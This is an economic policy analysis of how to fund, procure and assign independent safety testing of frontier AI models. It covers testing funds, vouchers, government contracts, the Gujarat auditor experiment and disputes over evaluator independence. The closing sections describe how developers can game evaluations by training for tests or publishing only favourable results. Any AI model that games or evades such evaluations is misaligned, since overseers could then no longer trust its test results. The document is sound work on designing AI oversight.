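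A promise of testing capacity is easier to break than a promise of vaccine supply, because a rival can hire away a testing team in a month, while a vaccine factory is hard to move. Kremer and colleagues suggest penalty clauses for interruptions in vaccine supply. A testing fund could require a deposit, or give a tester's unused share to another tester after a year of missed targets.

Keeping the testing going after the money runs out is a harder problem. Once a vaccine factory exists, each extra dose is fairly cheap, so companies in the pilot could keep supplying at the lower price after the subsidy ended. A testing campaign would still cost $250,000 in the fund's sixth year, mostly for people's time. Unless donors refilled the fund or another buyer appeared, the teams would break up. A commitment would work better for an automated test, which is expensive to build but cheap to run on each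 new model.

### When the test goes out of date

Five years is a long time to keep buying the same test. Cisco had to build its own benchmark for its new security models because it could not find a suitable one, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Harder tests can cost far more. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a version of a popular benchmark in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying five flaws would use up most or all of the $300,000 the fund pays for a campaign.

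A test result can also become outdated even if no new model comes out. Developers keep improving models after the main training, for example by training them further or connecting them to new tools. Open Philanthropy points out that researchers do not yet understand how these changes affect what a model can do. The contract should therefore state which version of the model the team tested and with which tools.

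Tests go out of date, so the fund could fix the question and the amount of effort for five years but let the panel replace the tasks every six months. It will still be worth asking in 2031 whether safeguards hold against 1,600 hours of expert work, but a particular list of tasks may be useless by next summer. A new list should apply only to campaigns that have not started, or a team could finish its work and find that it no longer qualified.

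The price has to change with the amount of work required. If the panel raised the requirement to 2,000 hours, each campaign would cost another $40,000 and the tester's margin would fall from $50,000 to $10,000. A funder could use such revisions to cut testers' margins after they had invested, which is another form of the hold-up problem. A formula that added $100 to the price for each extra hour would prevent this, but it would raise the price to $340,000, and the fund could then buy only about 176 campaigns.

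The formula should also allow the price to fall. A reader replying to *Pulling on AI safety with money* argued that AI systems may already be able to work on the few safety problems that a funder can specify very precisely. The same may be true of testing. If AI agents replaced half of the specialists' hours, a fixed price of $300,000 would give the tester a windfall.

### Credits for small developers and public bodies

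The funder approves a list of evaluators and gives testing credits to organisations that could not otherwise afford testing. Each organisation chooses a test that is useful at the time, so the funder does not have to design one. Credits therefore work better than a five-year specification when circumstances change, provided they expire after a year or so.

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities already work much like a voucher scheme. They cover AI for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, and the subsidy is deducted from the price of a test, according to the French testing laboratory LNE. TEF-Health, the health-care facility, offers small and medium-sized companies a discount or free testing, depending on the call for applications, and charges larger companies a set rate.

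In one call, TEF-Health made its services free. Applicants had to declare that they had received no more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three fiscal years, and their products had to be past the earliest stages of development. Companies received services rather than cash, so they could not spend the subsidy on anything else. The aid limit suits small product tests, but one testing campaign at the hypothetical fund's price would use up most or all of a company's allowance.

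Singapore has planned a similar subsidy. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) describes a programme that introduces companies using generative AI to specialist testers. A pilot in early 2025 paired 17 companies with 16 testers. The organisers said they were working towards paying part of the testers' fees, and that one condition would be doing the work in Singapore. Each pair has three months to finish testing and write a case study for publication, but the test results stay confidential.

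These schemes mostly help with testing that has some commercial value. The European Commission's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* presents its discounts as a way to help small firms bring prototypes to market. Singapore's programme covers applications but not the underlying models, and the risks it lists include invented answers and leaks of private data. Korea gives AI vouchers to small businesses and medical institutions, but the OECD's *Korea's AI Voucher Programme* describes them as support for adopting AI, so they are not a precedent for paying testers.

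Some of the companies that use a voucher would have bought the test anyway. Suppose a government gives ten companies a $50,000 voucher each, and six of them had already budgeted for testing. The $500,000 then pays for only four additional tests, which works out to $125,000 per additional test. Restricting vouchers to very small firms, or to risks that customers don't pay to test for, would lower that cost.

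A developer with a credit also has a reason to choose an easy test or a lenient evaluator, while public bodies have less reason to. A health ministry checking whether a popular model could help someone start an epidemic would have no product to protect and could publish the answer. Credits for ministries, hospitals and regulators might therefore buy more of the neglected testing than credits for developers. But if only a few teams can do the work, extra credits will partly push up their fees. A capacity commitment addresses that shortage directly, so a funder might need both.

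### A right to faster review

A priority review voucher shortens the wait for a review, so developers have no reason to buy one unless a government can make them wait. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). But these agreements are voluntary, as is the wider testing framework that the government announced in June.

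Suppose a government did require approval, the review took 30 days and a voucher cut it to 10. If the new model would earn its developer $10 million in profit a day, the voucher would be worth

20 days × $10 million = $200 million

That is the most this developer would pay. The $10 million should also count only the extra profit from the new model. If customers would otherwise have kept using the old one, which earned $7 million a day, the new model would add only $3 million a day, and the voucher would be worth $60 million.

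Even $60 million would be far too much for a single test campaign, and $200 million would pay for about 105 trials like the one with novices. The government would therefore have to reserve vouchers for large testing programmes, which few non-profits could finance in advance. METR would face another obstacle, because selling a voucher to an AI company would mean taking the company's money.

The voucher's value would also depend on the government's ordinary reviews staying slow. If the government hired more reviewers and cut the ordinary review to 15 days, the voucher would save only five days and its value would fall from $200 million to $50 million. Voucher holders would so have a reason to lobby against faster reviews for everyone else.

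Ageing tests pose a different problem for review vouchers than for commitments. A drug that earned a voucher usually still works years later, but a report on a 2026 model may be of little use by the time the holder redeems the voucher in 2028. Testers might also repeat an old test on a new model to earn another voucher, much as companies earned vouchers in medicine by registering decades-old drugs. A short expiry date and a requirement for new work would limit both problems, but a voucher that expires soon is worth less to buyers.

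### Less scrutiny for another model

The main objection to a review voucher is that the reward for testing one danger is less scrutiny of a different model. This is less of a problem with drugs, because the company has finished its clinical trials before the review starts and the FDA examines the same evidence in less time. In AI, much of the testing would happen during the review.

Suppose that every 10 days of testing finds 40% of the serious flaws that remain. A 30-day review would find about 78% of them (1 − 0.6³), and a 10-day review only 40%. If one model in 100 had a flaw that would do $100 billion of damage, the shorter review would add about $384 million to the expected damage (0.384 × 0.01 × $100 billion). That is almost twice what the voucher was worth to the developer. These figures are invented, but the developer that would pay most to shorten its review by 20 days probably has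 one of the most capable models, and those models most need a full review.

A voucher could shorten the wait for testing without changing the tests themselves. A model that would normally wait 20 days for 10 days of tests could move to the front of the queue. It would get the same scrutiny, but other developers would wait longer. This works only if the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers. A fee for using the voucher could pay for more reviewers, although, as with drug reviews, the government would still have to find and train them.

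A government could also choose a reward unrelated to safety review. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) proposes that AI companies give early, cheap access to their models to people who defend hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. It suggests that the government could approve data-centre sites faster in return. Faster approval could also reward testing, though IFP did not suggest this. People living near the sites would then bear some of the risk of a hurried decision.

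Transferable tax credits would avoid that risk. A tester could sell a $10 million credit to any profitable company for a little under $10 million, and the price would not collapse when the government issued more of them. But the cost would show up as lost tax revenue, so the scheme would lack the political appeal of a voucher that seems to cost nothing.

### Getting access to the model

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that even a well-funded tester needs the developer's permission. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. Testers also often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit.

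Outsiders often get only a few days to test a model before its release, which would be too short for a five-week campaign. The fund could accept tests of models already on sale, or ask developers to give testers access during training, as Apollo Research recommends.

Before opening the fund, the donors would need signed agreements from developers covering the length of access, the versions of the model and the number of requests a team may send. Otherwise the testers would bear a risk they cannot control. If a developer withdrew after a team had set aside five weeks, the tester would still owe $160,000 in wages, more than its profit on three completed campaigns. The fund could cover those wages and name the developer publicly.

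Developers worry about security as well as embarrassment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds broad agreement among researchers that secure facilities and procedures can give outsiders deeper access while protecting trade secrets. It also reports that companies have not put in place everything that is technically possible. A fund could pay for such a facility with an upfront grant, since every tester would use it and none would want to build it alone.

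Testers can get access to a model most easily when its developer spends a testing credit on it. A public body with a credit would still need to get access from the developer, like any other outsider. With a review voucher, a developer might give a tester access in exchange for the first chance to buy the voucher. This would help the tester get started, but the tester would then be judging a company it hoped to sell to.

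A commitment could start with open-weight models, which testers can download and run without asking the developer for access. Teams could hire staff and develop methods while the donors negotiated access to closed models. Open-weight models also need thorough testing because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

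## Can governments pay for AI testing through procurement?

A government can buy tests as it buys other research. It can also refuse to buy untested AI, which leaves the supplier to arrange and pay for the testing. European, British and American agencies already buy tests on a small scale. Requiring tests as a condition of purchase could raise more money, but a developer will comply only if doing so costs less than the government's business is worth.

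### The European Commission's tender

In 2025 the European Commission sought bids for €9,080,000 of technical help with AI safety for its AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains that the office may evaluate general-purpose models itself, and that the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model. Because of these powers, the contractors should depend less on developers' goodwill than other outside testers do. Enforcement began in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) lists weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks it covers.

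The tender has a separate lot for each of these risks. The lot for cyberattacks has the largest budget, at €2 million. The lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has €1.8 million, as does the lot for loss of control. The lots for harmful manipulation and for "sociotechnical" risks, such as discrimination, have €1.2 million each. The remaining €1.08 million is for software to test AI agents.

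Contractors on the risk lots hold workshops with the AI Office to decide which scenarios matter and how much capability would be too much. They also build tests that only the Commission can see, brief officials on new developments, and run adversarial testing and uplift studies on request.

Specialists won several of the lots. FAR.AI leads the three-year weapons project with SecureBio and SaferAI, a group that models AI risks. Its three subcontractors are listed in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). SecureBio (2026) will supply its existing virology test, write new ones and compare models' scores with those of human experts. METR and the research group Epoch AI are working on loss of control under contracts awarded in late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical work, which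 runs to the end of 2028.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes how low pay and slow procedures have made it hard for the office to hire staff, so buying expertise makes sense. Doing so also gives METR a customer whose money it can accept.

But the sums are small. The weapons budget is roughly what the novice trial cost, and it has to cover three years of work by six organisations. At €600,000 a year, it would pay for one or two people at AVERI's rate of about $460,000 each. Unless the Commission finds more money, any uplift study it requests will have to be much smaller than the novice trial.

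### British and American contracts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has bought work on a similar scale. Its parent department, DSIT, paid Pattern Labs £459,000 to design cyberattack evaluations over nine months and to justify why its set of tests was comprehensive (DSIT, 2024). A month later, the institute signed a £2.3 million contract, lasting just over five months, for running a fund for outside evaluations. AISI (2025) says the aim was to massively increase the number of tests it could use.

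The largest of these contracts, from July 2025, pays Rethink Priorities UK £5 million for research and evaluations on models' cyber abilities and their capacity to act on their own. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%. Many organisations will evidently compete for this kind of work, even if few can run a laboratory trial.

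The US government buys AI tests through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. In August 2025, NIST signed ordering agreements with five organisations, including SecureBio, Deloitte and the research contractor Battelle, to develop tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) sets a ceiling of $3 million and a first period of one year, with up to four more.

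An ordering agreement fixes the terms of future purchases but does not commit the government to making any. By December 2025 SecureBio had received one order, for $331,800, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. A company that hired a team hoping to earn the full $3 million would have done so at its own risk.

NIST also ordered a year of work on cyber evaluation tasks from the contractor Analygence, for up to $2.1 million. HigherGov (2025) shows that only two firms bid, in a competition limited to small businesses, and that NIST had committed $813,700 about a quarter of the way through the year.

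### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover joint research and tests after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and testing can take place on classified systems. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

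The 2026 agreements build on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that both earlier agreements have since been renegotiated.

NIST's announcement doesn't mention either side paying the other. Presumably CAISI pays its own evaluators, and the developers cover the cost of supplying the models and helping run them. The arrangement is cheap for both sides. The government learns what a model can do before its public release, and the developer gets a free assessment from people with access to classified information. But the agreements give CAISI no extra money, so its budget still limits how many tests it can run and how thorough they are.

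### Paying a team to stand by

An availability payment would pay a team for being ready, which none of these arrangements clearly does. Its value depends on how often the government needs a test.

The eight specialists in the earlier example of a test campaign cost $1.6 million a year, at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours each. They can run up to ten campaigns a year, and each campaign adds $90,000 for computing, security and management. The government could pay $300,000 per campaign, or an annual standby fee of $1.6 million plus $90,000 per campaign.

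| Campaigns in the year | Government's cost, paying per campaign | Government's cost, with standby fee | Team's profit or loss if paid per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.90 million | $1.87 million | −$0.97 million |
| 8 | $2.40 million | $2.32 million | $0.08 million |
| 10 | $3.00 million | $2.50 million | $0.50 million |

In a quiet year, the government pays about twice as much with a standby fee as it would without one. But without the fee, the team would lose almost $1 million and might not exist the following year. Unlike a stockpiled vaccine, which only ages, testers paid to stand by can use the time to write new tests and practise on open-weight models.

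A team paid a standby fee can make money by keeping fewer people than it promised. If it employs four specialists instead of eight, it saves $800,000 a year and can hope to find freelancers when the government calls. If it would succeed half the time, one surprise exercise a year has a 50% chance of catching it, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 million, the entire standby fee, to make cheating unprofitable. With two exercises, the chance rises to 75%, and a penalty of about $1.1 million is enough.

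To run an exercise, an official could pick a random date, plant a weakness in a copy of an open-weight model, and give the team five working days to start. All eight people would have to be named in the contract or be approved replacements. Some exercises should use a closed model, because a ready team is little help if the developer takes three weeks to grant access. An exercise cannot show whether the team would recognise a danger that the organisers had not thought of.

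### Refusing to buy untested AI

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, partnered with CAISI in March 2026. CAISI provides testing tools and advice for USAi, GSA's AI platform for federal workers, and the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA presents the partnership as a way to adopt AI faster and with more confidence. Agencies will learn more about what they are buying, but the announcement does not require vendors to pass a safety test before selling to them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making federal sales depend on a safety review.

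Agencies left to choose their own tests will mostly check whether AI does their work well. A formula from Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, helps to explain why. They treat procurement as one of four ways in which markets can govern AI, and value an AI system to its buyer as

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the buyer's average expected return, σ(X) is how much that return could vary, and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. If an agency expects $10 million of benefit, with a σ of $4 million and a λ of 0.5, the system is worth $8 million to it ($10 million − 0.5 × $4 million). A reliability test that halved σ would raise that to $9 million, so the agency should pay up to $1 million for the test. A test of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon would change none of these numbers. Moreira Tomei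 and colleagues note that the expected return leaves out harm to others unless the buyer adds it. Few agencies would choose to impose a condition aimed at such harm, so Congress or the White House would have to do it.

The closest precedent is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which covers the security of cloud services sold to federal agencies. The supplier typically hires and pays an accredited assessor, and a government official then decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can reuse the results, so the supplier does not have to start again with each one.

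FedRAMP shows that suppliers will pay for tests to win government business, though they may recover the cost in their prices. But authorisation has often taken a year or more and can cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. A year is far too long for AI, so an AI version could approve a developer's testing programme once, then require a short check of each new model.

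The European Commission's model clauses for public buyers write safety duties into purchase contracts by passing obligations from the AI Act on to suppliers. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, warns that this also copies the Act's shortcomings into the contracts. A purchase condition based on a weak test would likewise copy the test's weaknesses into the contract.

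Some government buyers have asked for very little testing. The Intercept found that Pentagon contracts had AI companies forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon allowed when it awarded four such contracts. The Pentagon had also recently halved its office for operational testing.

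### The June 2026 order and the secret framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a government review of some AI models before release. The review covers only cyber capabilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises defending government computer systems.

The National Security Agency (NSA) administers classified benchmarks for the review, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final order authorises no "mandatory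 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

The White House completed the detailed framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Developers had reason to wonder how voluntary it was, because within two weeks of the order the government had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) saw the ban as a possible preview of how the government would regulate AI.

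By early September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports criticism from the non-profit Protect Democracy and allegations that the framework could hide corruption. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

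Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. The European tender also pays for tests that only the Commission can see. Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify. An independent team cannot build a test for a threshold it does not know, and a purchasing officer cannot put an unpublished standard in a contract. The public also cannot tell whether officials treat rival developers alike.

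Another concern is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, but taxpayers rather than suppliers would pay for the assessments. According to the paper, this would take extra time and money, but the cost would be manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

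### How much can a government customer demand?

Sales to the government may be a small share of a frontier developer's revenue, so a testing requirement that delays a release may deter the developer more than the price of the test. Suppose a developer makes $200 million a year in profit from federal sales. It would pay $2 million for a laboratory trial to keep that business. But if the requirement also delayed a new model by 20 days, at $10 million in lost profit a day, the loss would equal a year's federal profit. The developer might then give up the government as a customer, or sell it an older model that had already passed. Agencies that rely on one supplier would find it especially hard to refuse the older model.

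A developer could also build a carefully tested version for the government and sell a different one to everybody else. To protect outsiders, the condition would have to cover the model the public uses.

Political changes can also threaten public money for testing. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that the administration has proposed cutting the budgets of both NIST and CAISI, even though its own AI plan relies on them. Axios reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. An evaluator with a one-year American order has little protection against such changes, while the European contracts covering weapons risks and sociotechnical risks run for about three years. Congress could offer more certainty by setting aside several years of testing money up front, as it did for medicines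 under Project BioShield.

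## Who should choose the testers, and how can gaming be limited?

A funder can set aside plenty of money for testing and still learn little if the company being tested picks the tester. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors. Auditors on the new terms were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution limit. Under two recent proposals for AI testing, companies would similarly pay into a common pool and someone else would pick the tester.

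### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

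Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules. They also randomly chose the auditor that each factory in the new system had to use. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of about $900, which covered the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

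Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, and the new system cut that share by 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

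Factories responded by reducing pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), though capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to cut off from electricity. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

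All the changes came as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, if factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient will win business even if someone rechecks a few readings. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

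### Which parts would work for AI?

The six companies that promised the White House they would hire safety auditors by December 31, 2026 will choose the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories did. The promise is voluntary, and Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Some auditors want tighter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the White House deal. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, and both writers could gain from stricter rules. But the cheap audits in Gujarat suggest that the worry about undercutting is reasonable.

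Central payment and an adequate fee would transfer easily to AI, but random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms with similar skills, while only a few teams can run a laboratory trial like the one with novices. A developer would soon get to know all of them. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex audits.

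Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against a fixed limit, and the regulator could punish a factory that exceeded it. AI testers have no agreed limit for most dangers, and the American government's testing framework is voluntary. An accurate report may therefore change an AI company's behaviour less than it changed a factory's in Gujarat. The European Commission's powers are closer to those of Gujarat's regulator, because it can ask a developer to restrict a model.

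Repeat checks would also catch fewer lazy testers in AI than in factory audits, because the dangers are rarer. About 44% of factory readings under the old rules were really above the limit, so an auditor who invented a clean result was often wrong. Suppose that one AI model in five has a dangerous ability, and that a second team repeats one test campaign in five and finds the ability 90% of the time when it is there. A tester that did no work and reported a clean result would be caught only 3.6% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9). If doing no work saved the tester $200,000, the penalty would have to exceed about $5.6 million to deter it.

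Planting weaknesses would work better. If the organisers secretly planted a weakness in a fifth of campaigns, a tester that did no work would miss every one, and a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for contracts in which the client secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They considered repeat measurements a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies anyway. However, a planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one.

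### The AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press. Leading AI companies might each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into it. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Five companies paying $30 million each would raise $150 million, which is less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic's plans with Accenture imply.

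The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, partly because rivals that pool money can face antitrust problems. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Assessors would need a track record in adversarial testing and good security of their own. They would switch companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

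Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. A pool would cut the financial tie between one company and its assessor, but assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole. If the contributors controlled the non-profit's board, they could favour lenient methods, or steer the budget away from dangers whose discovery would delay every company's products. Giving contributors a minority of seats and publishing the reasons for each award would reduce this risk.

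Companies can also easily leave a voluntary fund. If one that supplied a fifth of the money disliked a report, it could stop paying, and the others would have to make up the loss or cut testing. The AI Safety Fund illustrates the risk of relying on voluntary contributions, since its backers have announced no plan to refill it. Collecting five years' contributions in advance would weaken the threat to leave, but fewer companies would join.

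Basing contributions on capital spending could also cause disputes. A developer that rents computing power has little capital spending, while a company that builds data centres has a lot and can argue that much of it serves other purposes.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Private firms would conduct the audits under government oversight, much as accredited accountants audit public companies. The case for using private firms is that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence.

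That reasoning also counts against the clearinghouse, which would be federal too. An administration could withdraw accreditation from an auditor it disliked or give that auditor's work to others. Assigning audits by public lottery would limit officials' discretion over who gets the work, but they could still withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Opt-in fees have the same weakness as the Assessment Fund's contributions, because the developers most likely to fail an audit have the least reason to join. The government could give them more reason to join by buying AI only from members, but this would have little effect on a developer that sells mostly to private customers.

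Accreditation alone would not prevent lenient audits, since Gujarat's lenient auditors all had certificates. Under a rival proposal from the advocacy group Fathom, the government would set safety standards and licensed verifiers would compete for business. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that developers would opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. But if developers chose their own verifiers, a reputation for leniency could be as valuable as it was in Gujarat. Under the clearinghouse, that reputation would not bring a verifier more work.

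Whoever writes the rules also decides what auditors look for. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even a clearinghouse that assigned auditors fairly would leave the most neglected dangers untested if it mainly required checks for ordinary faults.

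### The dispute over evaluators' donors

Neutral assignment helps only if some of the testers are independent. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies. Critics objected that METR and similar groups were too close to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good. Donors linked to the movement have funded much AI safety work.

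The Trump administration was attacking the movement at the same time. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk, according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

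Bass (2026) made the most specific accusation, in a post on X. Bass claimed that METR depends on Anthropic's success because the foundation Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds much of the field, and concluded that METR was on Anthropic's payroll. That would not follow even if the figures were right, because a foundation's grants are not payments from the companies whose shares it owns. But the concern is reasonable, because METR's ban on money from developers and their employees does not cover a donor whose wealth rises with a developer's share price.

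METR's personal ties are better documented. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' rules applied to it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

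AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked for a developer are well suited to testing its models. METR says it avoids conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

The dispute continued in November, when the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published conditions for embedded evaluation, including that evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that many of the group's own members meet this condition. He describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He criticises this structure, not anyone's honesty. He applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable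 outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

Many outsiders would probably distrust testers with ties to developers, and a report that people distrust may not change what a government or company does. But excluding everyone with such ties could leave nobody able to run the hardest tests. The Gujarat experiment is somewhat reassuring because the same auditors became more honest when their terms changed. However, assigning auditors by lot there also separated them from their usual clients, which random assignment could not do in a field where most evaluators and developers already know one another. Consultancies can have ties too, as Accenture does to Anthropic. Public money and more testers from universities and government laboratories would reduce the problem, but would take years to build up.

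### How developers can game a test

A developer can mislead even an independent tester. It can pass a test without making its model safer, just as drug companies earned vouchers for decades-old medicines.

#### Training for the test

Some of today's evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models, according to Curi, so developers have long had a reason to raise their scores. Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer trained a model for a particular test, because test questions also leak into training data by accident. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that fixed benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how a model performs in real use.

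The usual way to limit gaming is to hide the test questions from developers. But a tester who sends questions to a model on the developer's computers may reveal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) reviews methods for secure outside testing and finds that they rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. AVERI kept its questions from Google in 2026, but only after costly legal work. Secrecy also prevents other scientists from checking whether the questions are good. A funder could publish each set after retiring it, but would then have to pay for a new one.

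#### Publishing only the good results

Developers can also choose which results to publish. OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026 and offered a voluntary framework for reporting future ones. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Axios that relying on companies' goodwill was not enough.

Suppose an outside test finds a dangerous ability 70% of the time. A developer that commissions one test has a 30% chance of a false clean report. If it secretly commissions five, it has an 83% chance of at least one clean report to publish (1 − 0.7⁵).

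A public register that lists each test before it starts would expose this. Testers also need a right to publish, which Anthropic has given METR's embedded team. Because a report could reveal trade secrets or a working attack, a neutral reviewer would have to remove such details by a fixed deadline. Some developers would refuse access on these terms, and the public would then learn nothing about their models.

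#### Restricting access

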